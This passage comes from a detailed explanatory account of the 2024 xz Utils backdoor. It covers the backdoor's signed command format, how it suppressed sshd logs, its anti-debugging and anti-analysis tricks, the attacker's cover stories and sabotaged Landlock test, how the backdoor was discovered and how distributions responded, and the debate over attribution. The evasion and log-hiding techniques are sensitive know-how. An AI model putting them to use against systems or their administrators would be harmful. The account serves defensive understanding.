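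If the result is larger than 3, the backdoor treats the key as ordinary. Random keys almost never give a result of 3 or less, so this check lets the backdoor quickly ignore normal connections. The other 240 bytes contain a signature, some settings and the command, all encrypted with the ChaCha20 cipher.

The backdoor's commands are encrypted, but anyone who records one can read it, because the encryption key is the first 32 bytes of the attackers' public key, which is in every copy of the backdoor. Commands must also be signed with Ed448, a strong signature scheme based on elliptic curves. The backdoor accepts only signatures made with the attackers' private key, so even researchers who had taken it apart could not use it against other people's servers.

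Each signature also covers a fingerprint of the key that identifies the server, so a command recorded at one server does not work on another. But in the format that *xzbot* gives, nothing in the signed data changes from one connection to the next, so someone could apparently send a recorded command to the same server again.

When a message fails any of these tests, the backdoor calls the real RSA_public_decrypt and the login attempt proceeds normally. Apart from a short delay, an infected server looks like a healthy one from outside. Valsorda pointed out that nobody could therefore write a reliable program to scan the internet for infected machines. Administrators had to check the library installed on each machine.

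If the signature is valid and the command type is 2, the backdoor passes the text to `system`, a standard function that runs it as a shell command. To show this, amlweems replaced the attackers' public key in an infected library with a new one, connected to a test server and ran a command that reported it was running as root. The client showed only a failed handshake, and the server's log had no entry at the normal level of detail.

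OpenSSH defends against attacks of this kind by dividing the work of each connection between a process with few privileges, which handles the network, and a monitor, which keeps root privileges. But the monitor also checks keys, so the backdoor ran there too. The process listing that accompanies *xzbot* shows the attacker's command starting directly from the monitor.

### Was it an authentication bypass?

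The backdoor allowed remote code execution. The attackers needed no account or password on the server, and their command ran before sshd had decided whether to let them in. Some early discussion described the backdoor as an authentication bypass, a way to log in without valid credentials, but Valsorda corrected this in posts from the first two days.

This is the better description of how the backdoor worked, but later analysis showed it to be incomplete. Securelist's *Hook analysis* found that command types 0 and 1 can enable root logins that the administrator has disabled and replace the functions sshd uses to check passwords and keys. The attackers could then log in with any user name and password, or with a fake key. One variant takes further commands from fake keys that the attackers offer during login. Type 3 only closes the connection. Przymus and Durieux list both abilities. The login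 bypass was an extra feature that required the same signature as the other commands, so an ordinary visitor could never have logged in with a wrong password.

The backdoor could hide the attackers' logins, which sshd would normally record. Securelist found that it could take over sshd's logging function and suppress nearly all of its messages. It turned records of successful logins into records of failed ones. It still let through the message about a closed connection, presumably because a log with no trace of the connection would have looked stranger. It also replaced the attackers' special key with an empty one so that none of its contents could end up in a log.

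No one knows what the attackers planned to run through the backdoor. According to an article quoted in Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor*, nobody has seen any code that they sent through it.

### How it resisted analysis

People who examine an unknown program usually start by searching it for readable text, as the security centre SANS ISC notes, because the names of files and functions can reveal a lot. The backdoor contained no such text. It recognised strings with a trie, a tree-shaped table in which each path spells out one string and ends in a number. To find the function `system`, for example, the code searched the names in memory for one that the trie matched to a certain number. Analysts recovered the strings by decoding the table, but this took time.

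The attackers hid their public key in the backdoor's machine code. On x86-64 processors, some simple instructions have two encodings that do the same thing and look identical in a normal listing, so the choice between them can store one bit. According to Securelist, the backdoor scanned 456 of its own instructions in this way to rebuild the key. An Ed448 public key has 57 bytes, or 456 bits. Kaspersky's analysts were baffled at first because the key seemed to come from ordinary working code, as if the attackers had created the public key before the private one.

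Many of the backdoor's functions had names resembling those of real functions in liblzma. The backdoor also misused a real one, lzma_alloc, which normally reserves memory. The attackers passed it a fake helper function and, instead of an amount of memory, a number representing the name they wanted to look up. To anyone reading the code, this looked like a compression library reserving memory.

Other measures prevented the backdoor from starting when someone might be watching. Freund found that it ran only if the program had been started as /usr/sbin/sshd. (Securelist and Lins and colleagues print the path as /usr/bin/sshd, but Freund's tests and the *xzbot* listing agree on /usr/sbin/sshd.) The variable TERM, which describes a user's terminal, also had to be unset. It is normally set when a person starts a program by hand and unset when systemd starts a service, so an investigator who ran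 sshd from the command line at first saw nothing wrong. Settings that make the loader report on its work also stopped the backdoor. Securelist also found a kill switch, a variable with a long, meaningless name and value that turned the backdoor off. The attackers may have wanted it to protect their own machines.

Some functions checked for debuggers, which developers use to pause and examine other programs. A debugger commonly marks the place to pause by overwriting an instruction. Every function in the backdoor began with the same instruction, so the code could check whether that instruction was still there. smx-smx describes another check for tampering with the address to which a function would return. If that check failed, the function stopped without doing anything. These defences slowed people down, but the main outline of the attack was public within two days.

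A normal login does not need the malicious functions, so another possible defence is to remove code that a program does not normally use. *MergeShuffle* (2026) presents a tool that rebuilds a shared library around the code that a program needs in normal use. Its developers reproduced the backdoor and rebuilt the infected liblzma on the basis of an ordinary SSH connection. Ordinary connections still worked afterwards, but the backdoor connection failed. However, the developers knew what they were trying to remove, and a library reduced in this way might also lack legitimate code that a program rarely needs.

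### The Valgrind errors and version 5.6.1

Version 5.6.0 came out on 24 February. On 4 March, testers of Red Hat's distributions began to see errors from Valgrind, a tool that runs a program and reports improper use of memory. The errors pointed to _get_cpuid, the entrance to the backdoor. Freund explained that the backdoor was written for a particular layout of the stack, the memory where functions keep temporary data, and that a different layout in some configurations caused the errors and sometimes crashed the program.

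Jia Tan now had to repair the backdoor without drawing attention to the test files. The ifunc code contained a real error, which Jia Tan fixed on 5 March. On 8 March, Jia Tan presented another commit as a fix for the Valgrind errors, but it did not fix them. Cox calls it "a misdirection, but an effective one". Jia Tan made the actual repair on 9 March by replacing the two test files. The stated reason was that the original files contained random data from Jia Tan's own machine, while the new ones used a fixed starting value so that others could reproduce them. This was a good excuse because it sounded like an improvement in openness, but a suspicious reviewer could have asked for the program that generated the files.

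Version 5.6.1 came out the same day. Cox and Freund between them identify the main differences.

| | 5.6.0 | 5.6.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Valgrind errors | In some configurations | Repaired |
| Names of the malicious functions | Present in the library | Removed |
| Separate check for Linux | None | One that works, repeated five times, and one that does nothing |
| How to update the scripts | Replace the existing test files | Add a new test file |
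| Landlock test | Working, with a minor flaw | Sabotaged in one of the two build systems |

Version 5.6.1 added a new way to update the backdoor's scripts. On each of its two runs, the script searched the test folder for a file containing two particular strings of characters. If it found one, it decoded and ran whatever lay between them. No such file existed yet. Cox concludes that the attackers had learned how awkward it was to replace test files and wanted to be able to add one instead. They evidently expected to maintain the backdoor through future releases.

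### The Landlock change

On 26 February, two days after the first release, Jia Tan wrote another malicious change that had no obvious connection with sshd. It concerned Landlock, a Linux kernel feature that lets a program give up access to files it does not need. The xz command uses Landlock as a sandbox to limit the damage if a specially made archive exploits a bug in xz.

Velvindron (2024) posted the commit to the Openwall list. Its message gave a sensible reason: the old test only looked for a certain header file, which did not prove that the system supported Landlock. Collin confirms that they had discussed the need for a better test. The new one tried to compile a short program and enabled the sandbox if this succeeded. But a stray full stop at the beginning of a line in CMakeLists.txt meant that the program could never compile, so the build always left the sandbox out. A list member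 writing as sjw (2024) explained this, passing on the discovery from commenters on GitHub. On 30 March Collin removed the full stop and called the test "sabotaged" in his commit message.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* dates this change to 28 February, two days later than the commit itself. Git records separately when someone writes a change and when someone applies it, and Cox lists Collin as the person who applied this one, which may explain the difference. The timeline also places the error in the configure script, but Collin's correction concerns only CMake, one of the two systems for building xz. The malicious scripts worked through configure, which belongs to the other system, so the Debian and Fedora packages that contained the backdoor probably still had a working sandbox.

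The change did not help the backdoor, because the sandbox protects the xz command, not sshd. Cox thinks it was preparation for something else, though he can't say what. It is hard to excuse the full stop as an accident, because Jia Tan typed it three days after adding the backdoor files, though an honest programmer could easily have made the same mistake.

### Skilled and careless work

Valsorda thought this might be the best-executed supply chain attack that anyone had described in public. The compiled part justifies the praise, because its developers understood the loader's internal records, knew that OpenSSH checks a certificate's signature before it trusts the signer, and made sure that nobody who discovered the backdoor could take it over. They prepared their excuses just as well, with an ordinary and sometimes true explanation for almost every suspicious step.

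The scripts are less impressive. The Linux check in 5.6.1 never stops anything because the attackers left out the spaces around an equals sign. Another check makes sure that the two test files exist, which is unnecessary because the script itself comes from them. About a dozen commands refer to variables that nothing sets, and Cox guesses that these are either leftovers from debugging or places for later additions. In the compiled part, one of the three functions that the backdoor tries to replace is not in the current sshd, and Securelist suggests that it was left over from the tool the attackers used to make their keys.

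The attackers may have been in a hurry. Systemd's developers had mentioned in late January that they might stop loading liblzma automatically, which would have cut the backdoor off from sshd, and they formally proposed the change on 29 February. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, whom Cox cites, speculates that this hastened the attack. Haste would help explain why the attackers released 5.6.0 with an error that an ordinary testing tool exposed within ten days. But the error appeared only in some configurations, which the attackers may not have tried.

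The scripts were untidy, but this did not give the attack away. Other people noticed faults in the more sophisticated compiled code, which made an assumption about the stack and was slow to start. It had to search long tables of function names, and it looked them up in a trie to avoid containing any readable text, which probably made the search slower. The backdoor added about half a second to each SSH login, enough for Freund to notice.

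## March and April 2024: the chance discovery and what it prevented

Freund noticed the slow logins while testing a change to PostgreSQL, which he had worked on for about 15 years, much of that time on its speed. He gave his fullest account ten days after the disclosure, on the podcast *Oxide and Friends* (2024). A colleague had written the change to make reading from disk faster, and Freund wanted to be sure that it did not slow down queries whose data was already in memory. He was looking for a difference of only one or two per cent, and his results varied too much from run to run, so he checked whether another program was interfering with the measurements.

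Several sshd processes were briefly using a lot of processor time. The machine was directly on the internet, where automated programs constantly try to log in, but sshd should have needed very little processor time to reject them. Freund wrote in a comment on LWN's *A backdoor in xz* (2024) that the attempts were failing immediately because the user names were wrong. He ran a profiler, which shows where a program spends its time. It showed sshd spending time in liblzma, a compression library, even though sshd had nothing to compress, but it could not identify the function.

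Then he remembered that about a month earlier, after a few package updates, Valgrind had started reporting improper memory access in his automated tests of PostgreSQL. He had looked into the errors, but then he had to travel and silenced the warning. His saved command history now reminded him that those errors had also involved liblzma.

In his public warning, Freund reported that a login attempt with a nonexistent user name took 0.299 seconds with a clean library and 0.807 seconds with the backdoored one. He also found that the slowdown appeared without a login attempt or even a running server. On an older computer, starting sshd just to print its help message took about half a second, but only about a hundredth of a second when the TERM variable was set and the backdoor stayed inactive.

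Finding the source took longer. When Freund compiled xz himself, he got a library without the backdoor, because he happened to have used GitHub's automatically generated archive. He therefore suspected Debian and sent its security team a preliminary report. Once he had found the same code in the upstream tarball, he looked up who had added the test files. It was Jia Tan, who by then was also the project's security contact. Freund told the podcast that a report through the normal channel would only have warned the attackers to use the backdoor while they still could.

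Red Hat's *Understanding Red Hat's response to the XZ security incident* gives Wednesday 27 March as the date of Freund's message to Debian, while Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* gives 28 March. Freund's public warning has a US west coast timestamp, so he may have written to Debian on the evening of the 27th, when it was already the 28th in Europe.

### The coincidences

Freund wrote on LWN that the discovery had required "a lot of coincidences". He happened to be testing performance, whereas before other PostgreSQL deadlines he had mostly reviewed and polished code. His machine ran Debian unstable, one of the few systems with the new xz, and was otherwise idle. He told The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2024) that the bursts of activity would not have stood out on most computers, because an open web browser also uses a fair amount of processor time. His machine's server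 processor had fairly slow cores, and he had not enabled its automatic speed boost, so the delay was longer than it would have been on his laptop. He had also switched off password logins; otherwise he might have assumed that sshd was using the processor for the encryption that passwords require.

Freund saw the Valgrind errors only because he happened to compile his tests with frame pointers, an option that makes profiling easier but also changes the stack layout, which the backdoor's developers had not allowed for. Fedora had just made this option its default, so its testers saw the errors too.

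Freund also found the backdoor only just in time. Debian imported version 5.6.1, which no longer caused the errors, at 22:53 on 27 March, according to Launchpad's *Change log for xz-utils package in Debian*. He was not sure he would have solved the puzzle if Debian had imported that version earlier.

The discovery owed something to Freund's habits as well as to luck. He used frame pointers because he often needed to see what a program was doing, and he dislikes processor activity that he can't explain. But he also said that he had dropped and resumed the investigation a couple of times, and that he might not have pursued it if he hadn't remembered the Valgrind errors.

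### The race to get the new version accepted

While Freund's tests were producing those errors, Jia Tan was asking distributions to update xz quickly. Jones (2024), who maintained Fedora's xz package, recalled that Jia Tan was "very insistent in emails" that Fedora should update. The emails began on 27 February, three days after version 5.6.0 came out.

The requests for Debian and Ubuntu to adopt version 5.6.1 came a month later. On 25 March Hans Jansen asked Debian to import it and offered a package he had already prepared. In his message, preserved in Debian's mailing list archive (2024), he promised that the release only fixed bugs, including a false Valgrind warning that could disrupt other projects' tests. Sebastian Andrzej Siewior, a Debian developer, imported it two days later. At 12:45 UTC on 28 March Jia Tan filed *Sync xz-utils 5.6.1-1 (main) from Debian unstable (main)* (2024),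 which asked Ubuntu to copy Siewior's package and made much the same argument about Valgrind. Debian's security team dated its rollback a little over two hours later.

Honest people also wanted the new version. In *Please sync xz-utils 5.6.0-0.2 from Debian experimental*, Nader (2024) asked Ubuntu on 29 February to take 5.6.0 because it had unpacked files 60% faster in his tests. Someone then pointed out that Launchpad, the site where Ubuntu manages its packages, had already copied it automatically from Debian. The attackers therefore needed little pressure to get 5.6.0 accepted. They had more reason to push 5.6.1, because developers were starting to ask about the errors in 5.6.0.

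The Linux kernel has its own copy of the code for unpacking .xz files. On 20 March Collin proposed listing himself and Jia Tan as its maintainers. Cox sees no sign that Collin meant any harm. According to Corbet, the patches reached linux-next, where developers test changes together, but never the main kernel.

Meanwhile, systemd's developers were about to break the link between sshd and liblzma for reasons unrelated to security. Under a proposal of 29 February, which Solar Designer quoted on the Openwall list, libsystemd would load a compression library only when a program needed one. The change was meant to shrink the small system image that Linux uses while starting up.

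Freund thinks this made the attackers hurry, because it is much harder for a library loaded after the program has started to redirect the program's functions. Solar Designer wrote only that "maybe" it had. Nobody outside the group knows what the attackers had read, so this is an inference from the dates, which support only part of it. Version 5.6.0 came out five days before the formal proposal, so only the two brief mentions in late January could have sped it up. The approval of the change on 5 March could have sped up 5.6.1, but the Valgrind errors were reason enough for a quick second release.

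Adrian Bunk suggested on Debian's mailing list that the attackers had a different deadline, which was to get 5.6.0 into the next long-term release of Ubuntu. Colin Watson (2024), a Debian developer, replied that they had not missed that deadline. The Ubuntu deadline explains the timing of the first release at least as well as the systemd change does, and the attackers may have had both in mind.

### Who had the backdoored versions, and for how long

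The table combines Cox's timeline and Debian's change log with several notices from distributions. The openSUSE dates and a list of other affected versions come from an advisory by the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK). Kali Linux's *All about the xz-utils backdoor* (2024) covers Kali, a distribution for security testers. The Alpine date comes from a chronology quoted in *Tumbleweed today*, on the openSUSE forum. Some of these sources differ by a day or two, perhaps because some record when a developer uploaded a package and others record when users could install it.

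| Distribution and channel | Version | Period in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Debian unstable | 5.6.0, then 5.6.1 for less than a day | 26 February to 28 March |
| Debian testing | 5.6.0 | 5 March until the rollback |
| Ubuntu 24.04 before release, mainly the "proposed" channel | 5.6.0 | Late February to about 28 March |
| Fedora 40 before release, test updates | 5.6.0 | About 27 February to 4 March, then with the backdoor inactive |
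| Fedora Rawhide, the development version | 5.6.0, then 5.6.1 | Late February to late March, inactive for part of March |
| openSUSE Tumbleweed and MicroOS | 5.6.0, then 5.6.1 | 7 to 28 March |
| Kali | 5.6.0 | 26 to 29 March |
| Arch and Gentoo, where sshd did not load liblzma | 5.6.0, then 5.6.1 | From 24 February; Arch changed its package on 28 March |
| Alpine, which does not use glibc | 5.6.1 | From 11 March |
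| Debian 12, released versions of Ubuntu, Fedora 38 and 39, Red Hat Enterprise Linux | None | Never |

CUHK's list for Debian starts earlier, with a test version that Debian received on 1 February. CUHK presumably included it as a precaution, because the files containing the backdoor were not in the repository until 23 February.

Most of these channels are for people who have agreed to test unfinished software. Tumbleweed, however, is a rolling distribution, so its users get new versions continuously instead of waiting for a stable release, and the backdoor reached them in their ordinary updates for three weeks.

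Accounts of Ubuntu's exposure conflict slightly. According to Ubuntu's *Xz/liblzma security update (post #2)*, the backdoored library was never in the daily test images of 24.04, and only people who had installed it by hand or chosen the proposed channel were at risk. Watson wrote that it had also been in the main archive for 24.04 "briefly". Both accounts can be true if nobody built an image from the archive during that time.

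Fedora 40 escaped the backdoor mostly by accident. "We got lucky for F40, not so much for F41", Jones wrote. He explained that he and his colleagues had reported the Valgrind errors to Jia Tan and had switched off ifunc because the errors seemed to involve it, which also kept the backdoor out. When 5.6.1 came out with a fix, Fedora 40 was already frozen for its beta and kept the older, harmless build. Rawhide, which was to become Fedora 41, got 5.6.1 with ifunc switched on again.

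Discussing his own review, he also said he thought Fedora's packagers would probably not have found the malicious code even after days of inspecting the tarball.

Michael Catanzaro estimated in a message on Fedora's development list (2024) that the test updates for Fedora 40 had contained a working backdoor for about a week. Fedora Magazine's *CVE-2024-3094: All Clear* later stressed, correctly, that the project had withdrawn the update before it entered the release. But a reader of the magazine's earlier alert (2024) pointed out that the pre-release version of Fedora 40 used the test channel by default. Anyone who had installed it and updated normally in the first days of March could have received the backdoor without choosing to test anything.

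### The response

Debian passed Freund's report to Red Hat, and Red Hat brought in the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. Eventually 48 organisations took part in the private discussion. They held the news back for one day at the suggestion of Solar Designer, who runs the mailing list where distributions share unpublished security problems. He wanted users to have an update to install when they heard about the backdoor, and he did not know how the attackers would react once they learned how much others knew.

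Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher, thought that even a day of secrecy was too long. He argued that the attackers already knew about the backdoor, so secrecy only prevented defenders from protecting themselves and helping with the analysis. Marc Deslauriers of Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, answered in the same Openwall discussion that publication could increase the number of malicious parties from one to 10,000. At that point nobody was sure that going back to an older version would be enough.

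Freund was also afraid that strangers would work out how to use the backdoor. They couldn't have, because only the attackers had the private key, but he did not know this until after he had published. In hindsight this supports Ormandy's position, since the only people who could do damage already knew about the backdoor. Even so, having the updates ready was worth a one-day delay.

Debian's replacement package contains the older 5.4.5 code but is numbered 5.6.1+really5.4.5-1, because package managers normally install an update only if its version number is higher. Jia Tan had also made release 5.4.5, though Collin later found nothing wrong with it. Ubuntu 24.04 kept the number, and a year later Deslauriers (2025) fixed an unrelated bug in a package still labelled 5.6.1+really5.4.5. Anyone who checks such a system by looking only for "5.6.1" will get a false alarm.

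Debian was also worried about its build machines. They compile packages inside copies of Debian's unstable release, so they had been running programs with the infected library. On 30 March Debian stopped building packages and began to reinstall the machines from its stable release. Debian developer Bastian (2024) wrote that nobody knew whether someone had tampered with them. Cascadian (2024) checked by recompiling recent updates for the stable release and comparing the results with the published files. *Reproducible Builds for recent Debian security updates* reports that everything Cascadian tested was identical, which was good evidence that the build machines had not altered their output.

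Debian had scheduled version 12.6, an update of its stable release, for 6 April. It postponed the update while it investigated (Norwood, 2024) and published it on 29 June (Debian, 2024).

Canonical went further, deleting every binary package it had built for Ubuntu 24.04 since 26 February and recompiling them all on newly installed machines. Zemczak (2024), in *Noble Numbat Beta milestone delayed*, announced that the beta would therefore move from 4 to 11 April. Phoronix's *Ubuntu 24.04 Beta Delayed Due To XZ Nightmare* noted that there was no sign that any other package had been infected. But the infected library had been present while Canonical was building those packages, and analysts were still analysing the backdoor on 3 April, so a week's delay was reasonable.

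Red Hat reinstalled all its own machines that had run the affected Fedora versions, and Fedora advised its users to do the same. In a message quoted on Fedora's discussion forum, Jones said he was reinstalling a couple of machines and had replaced his SSH keys. Neither Red Hat nor Fedora found evidence that anyone had used the backdoor.

### If Freund had not looked

Freund published his warning 34 days after the release of version 5.6.0. The final version of Ubuntu 24.04 was due 27 days later, on 25 April, according to the press report *Ubuntu 24.04 beta delayed due to malicious code in XZ Utils*. The attackers had therefore stayed hidden for more than half of the 61 days they needed before that release.

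If Freund had spent that week reviewing code, Ubuntu would probably have published its beta on 4 April with 5.6.0, or with 5.6.1 if someone had accepted Jia Tan's request. Three weeks later the backdoor would have been in a long-term release, which companies keep on their servers for years and many AI systems now run on. Debian 12 would have been unaffected because its rules keep out new upstream versions. Fedora 40 would have been safe at first, but a later update to 5.6.1 with ifunc enabled would have exposed it.

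Jones later said in *The Internet Was Weeks Away From Disaster and No One Knew*, a video presented by Derek Muller, that the world had been "weeks away from millions of internet servers being accessible" to the attackers. The dates support "weeks", but reaching millions of servers would have taken longer, since administrators do not replace their servers on the day a new version appears. The number would have grown each month until someone noticed.

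The systemd change would not have protected Ubuntu 24.04. On 30 March, a systemd developer writing as bluca (2024) explained in *A backdoor in xz* that the change was in the repository but would first appear in the next release. Ubuntu was days away from its beta, too late to adopt a new version of such a central component. Its developers could have copied over this one change, but they had no urgent reason to do so without knowing about the backdoor.

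Watson pointed out on LWN that the next version of systemd, which loads libraries on demand, would have kept liblzma out of sshd in distributions that adopted it. A contributor to Fedora's mailing list (2024) agreed that the change would have stopped this backdoor, but disliked it because loading libraries on demand makes it harder to tell which programs use them.

The systemd developer Lennart Poettering was more doubtful. In a comment that Solar Designer copied to the Openwall list, he argued that sshd would still load liblzma through libselinux, a security library. Solar Designer checked a few systems and found that libselinux did not load liblzma there. Even where it did, liblzma might reach sshd only with the login modules, after the table of addresses had become read-only and too late for the existing backdoor. Although new systems would have been safe from that backdoor, the attackers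 could have designed another that worked on them. Jia Tan still controlled the releases, and version 5.6.1 already had a way to add new code through an extra test file.

Others probably had their best chance of finding the backdoor in early March. Freund later thought that his old Valgrind report should have been enough by itself, because it showed calls into liblzma at a point in the program's startup where they made no sense. Fedora's testers had similar evidence but took it for an ordinary bug, and version 5.6.1 then removed the errors.

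After that, the main visible symptom was the half-second delay. People do pay attention to SSH, and a wide release would have exposed many more of them to the backdoor, including administrators whose programs log in to hundreds of machines. But Freund noted that plenty of software uses too much processor time without anyone caring. He did not believe the backdoor would have lasted for years, but he thought it would most likely have been found by investigating a real break-in, after attackers had already used it. A faster version could have stayed hidden even longer. He estimated that a backdoor that looked up only the functions it needed would have added perhaps tens of milliseconds, and he would not have noticed a few milliseconds.

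### Did the system work?

Corbet thinks two popular readings of the affair are both valid. One is that the free-software community proved its strength by catching and dismantling a sophisticated attack, and the other is that extraordinary luck saved everybody from the results of long neglect. He reasons that Freund was lucky but also belonged to a community with the tools and curiosity to investigate strange behaviour.

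The first reading is convincing for events from 28 March onwards. Freund could trace a slow login to a line in a build script because he had access to the source code, Debian's packaging history and the upstream repository. Distributions had replacements ready within about a day, and strangers had explained most of the attack by the end of the weekend.

It is much less convincing for the 33 days before that. Debian's automatic checks let the package into testing, Ubuntu copied it automatically, and an experienced packager at Fedora worked with Jia Tan in good faith. Of the ordinary safeguards, only the slow progress from development versions to stable releases clearly helped, because it gave Freund 34 days to find the backdoor by chance.

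Hardening may also have helped indirectly. Freund used to be sceptical of security measures that slow software down and that a skilled attacker can get around. He told *Oxide and Friends* that he had become less so, because the read-only table of addresses had forced the attackers into a complicated and noisy method. But by his account, most of the delay came from unnecessary searches. He suspected that less experienced people had overused techniques that someone more skilled had built for them. If so, the lucky discovery owed much to mistakes that a more careful group could avoid.

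## 2024 to 2026: who was behind Jia Tan, and whether there were others

As of December 2026, no government appears to have publicly blamed anyone for the xz attack, and no prosecutor appears to have announced charges. In *Half a Second*, a book about the case, Mastronardi (2026) writes that nobody has identified the operator and that perhaps nobody ever will.

A few weeks after the discovery, The Nightly, an Australian news outlet, reported that a Chinese citizen had boasted in an online chat of being responsible for the attack. The outlet had separate evidence that he was the son of a senior Chinese official and had state protection. The security expert Bruce Schneier told The Nightly that it was nice to have an attribution. But the man's family connection is not evidence that he wrote the backdoor. Nobody seems to have proved responsibility by signing a message with the attackers' private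 key. The real attackers could do this easily, and anyone could check the signature against the public key in the backdoor.

### What the attackers' methods suggest

Schneier had already written on his blog, Schneier on Security, that the backdoor and the way it got into the project "scream nation-state operation", and many other experts agreed. How well each piece of evidence supports them depends on how much more likely it would be if an intelligence service had run the operation than if the culprit were a criminal group after money, a private contractor building a backdoor to sell, or one skilled person. A contractor working on a government's orders counts as a state here, though outsiders may be unable to tell the two kinds of contractor apart. Zero Day's *Unmasking China's State Hackers* describes how China's Ministry of State Security set up shell companies to hire civilian hackers,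 so that the government could deny involvement.

The numbers in this table are rough guesses. A 5 means the evidence is five times as likely if a state was behind Jia Tan as it is under the alternative, and a 1 means it is equally likely either way.

| Evidence | State against criminal group | State against contractor | State against one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than two years of work before any return | 5 | 2 | 3 |
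| Several coordinated personas | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Email addresses with no other trace | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A backdoor that only the key-holder could use | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| No known attempt to profit | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The long preparation is the best evidence that a state was behind Jia Tan. Criminals have also taken over open-source projects by offering to help, but the best-known case was much faster. In 2018 a stranger volunteered to maintain event-stream, a JavaScript package whose author had lost interest, and within months it contained malicious code. Cox describes how the code stole bitcoin from users of one app, Copay. That attacker had specific victims and a quick way to get paid. A contractor would find it hard to work for two years without income on a project that might fail. One person could have done it out of obsession, but would have had to keep it up for years, probably alongside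 a job.

The personas are weaker evidence, because email accounts are free and one person can write all the messages. It is also unclear whether their empty histories suggest an intelligence service or count against one, since a service with plenty of staff could have given its personas a more convincing past.

Intelligence services have good reason to want a backdoor that nobody else can use, because their own country's servers run the same software. But criminals also want exclusive access, and a contractor couldn't sell a backdoor that a buyer's rivals could use for free.

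The lack of any known theft is weak evidence that a state, rather than criminals, was behind Jia Tan. The backdoor had reached mostly test systems when Freund exposed it, so a patient thief would still have been waiting for it to spread. A theft would not have ruled out a state either, since North Korea's government steals cryptocurrency on a large scale.

Multiplying each column favors a state over a criminal group by about 22 to 1, over a contractor by 2 to 1 and over one person by 13 to 1. This overstates the case for a state because the pieces of evidence overlap. Anyone patient enough to spend two years on a project would probably also invent supporters and protect the result with a key. More cautious ratios might be 8, 2 and 5. If all four explanations started out equally likely, those ratios would give a state a probability of about 55%, a contractor 27%, one person 11% and a criminal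 group 7%. A contractor's most likely customer would be a government, so a state was probably involved, either directly or as a customer, but the evidence is less decisive than Schneier's phrase suggests.

Some evidence also suggests that more than one person was involved. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2024) argues that more than one developer worked on the attack, and this fits Freund's impression that less experienced people had misused someone else's techniques. Securelist notes that the malicious commits of 23 to 26 February and 8 and 9 March were made at quite different hours from Jia Tan's earlier work. Its analysts speculate that a second person may have used the account to insert the code, though a single person rushing to meet a deadline would also work odd hours.

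### The study of commit times

On 30 March 2024, the day after Freund's warning, Rhea Karty and Simon Henniger published *XZ Backdoor: Times, Damned Times, and Scams*. They examined the local times and time zones that Git had saved with each commit in the xz repository. Nearly all of Jia Tan's commits had the zone UTC+8, which covers China, Singapore and the Philippines. A few had UTC+2 or UTC+3. Karty and Henniger concluded that Jia Tan lived in a place that uses UTC+2 and UTC+3, and usually changed the computer's time zone before working but sometimes forgot.

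They then converted all the commits to Eastern European time and found that most fell between about 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., typical office hours. Jia Tan had also worked through Chinese holidays such as Lunar New Year, but not on Christmas Day or New Year's Day. The Economist's *A stealth attack came close to compromising the world’s computers* repeated their estimate that Jia Tan was in a time zone two to three hours ahead of Greenwich.

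The few unusual time zones probably came from Collin, as explained earlier, although they seemed to be the strongest part of the study. Colomar made an argument similar to the study's on 10 April. He found 14 commits with these time zones among 690, more than others had counted because he included copies on other branches of the repository. The commits at UTC+2 were all from winter and those at UTC+3 all from summer, which excluded Moscow, where clocks do not change. He suggested Israel, but Finland, where Collin lives, changes its clocks in the same way. Colomar withdrew this part of his argument two days later. Bachmeyer remarked that the mistake had by then "gotten quite a bit of press".

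The working hours do not depend on that mistake, but the two main analyses of them disagree. Bachmeyer's script, mentioned earlier, put about 85% of Jia Tan's commits between noon and 5 p.m. UTC. In Eastern Europe that is 2 to 7 p.m. in winter and an hour later in summer, so an office worker there would have done surprisingly little in the mornings. Part of the disagreement may come from Bachmeyer's method, which counted when Jia Tan applied changes to the repository. A maintainer may write code all day but apply it in batches.

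Bachmeyer noted that the busy period would start at 9 a.m. in UTC−3, which covers parts of South America, but he thought this an unlikely base. He instead imagined an office with morning planning meetings and a fixed time for going home, and suggested "rogue state bureaucracy". However, the same hours would also suit a volunteer with a day job in Jia Tan's stated time zone.

The holidays are even harder to interpret. Colomar's list has commits by Jia Tan from 13 and 15 February 2024, during mainland China's week-long Lunar New Year holiday. But Jia Tan added the backdoor about ten days later, and almost anyone would have been working that close to it. Volunteers also often program more during holidays. If the break at Christmas means anything, it is mild evidence against Russia and Israel, where 25 December is an ordinary working day.

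All these times are easy to fake, because Git accepts whatever date and time zone the user's computer supplies. Bachmeyer is right that changing a time zone is much easier than pretending to keep different working hours, but faking the hours is not very hard either, since someone could finish the work in the morning and have a program submit it in the evening. The times at which GitHub and mail servers received Jia Tan's work are harder to forge, but they show only when someone chose to send it.

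Better records may exist. GitHub would have stored the network addresses Jia Tan connected from, and Google may have records of the Gmail account, but neither company has published any. The only address outsiders have reported came from the chat service Libera and belonged to a VPN in Singapore. That fits a persona from that part of the world, but a VPN hides its user's real location, so the address is weak evidence about the person behind the persona.

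### Experts who name a country and experts who do not

The security researcher known as the Grugq told The Economist that he suspected the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. The SVR had shown the patience and skill for such an attack in 2019 and 2020, when it put a backdoor into SolarWinds' network management program, Orion, to enter American government networks. But it did so by breaking into the company's systems, while Jia Tan spent years gaining the trust of xz's maintainer.

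The Grugq had also written, in a post that Michael Tsai collected on his blog, that "every intelligence agency in the world could run this campaign". He considered it mainly the kind of operation spies use to recruit and manipulate people, with technical work added. This is a good argument that a state was responsible, but it makes it harder to say which one.

Bachmeyer doubted the Israeli theory for a different reason from Colomar's. Jia Tan often worked late on what would have been Friday night in Israel and mostly took Sundays off, while hackers whom investigators had linked to Israel did the opposite. Bachmeyer still thought a country in UTC+2 or UTC+3 was a likely suspect, but he would not name it, and he believed most of the daily work happened elsewhere. Colomar had argued that the attackers were unlikely to have planted the unusual time zones as false clues, because they did not intend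 the attack to be discovered. Bachmeyer answered that competent intelligence services prepare false clues in advance, and that an attacker could choose a time zone because people would suspect a country in it.

Solar Designer, who moderated the discussion, did not want people to speculate about countries on his mailing list. In a message that Bachmeyer quoted, he argued that identifying Jia Tan would not obviously help protect other projects, which need defending whoever the attackers are. That argument is sensible for a mailing list of software developers, but it applies less to governments, which can punish people or threaten to. Bachmeyer thought that a proven attribution could cause a scandal and deter others. A weak attribution would deter nobody, however, and the public evidence is not strong enough to attribute the attack confidently to any country.

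### What the operation cost

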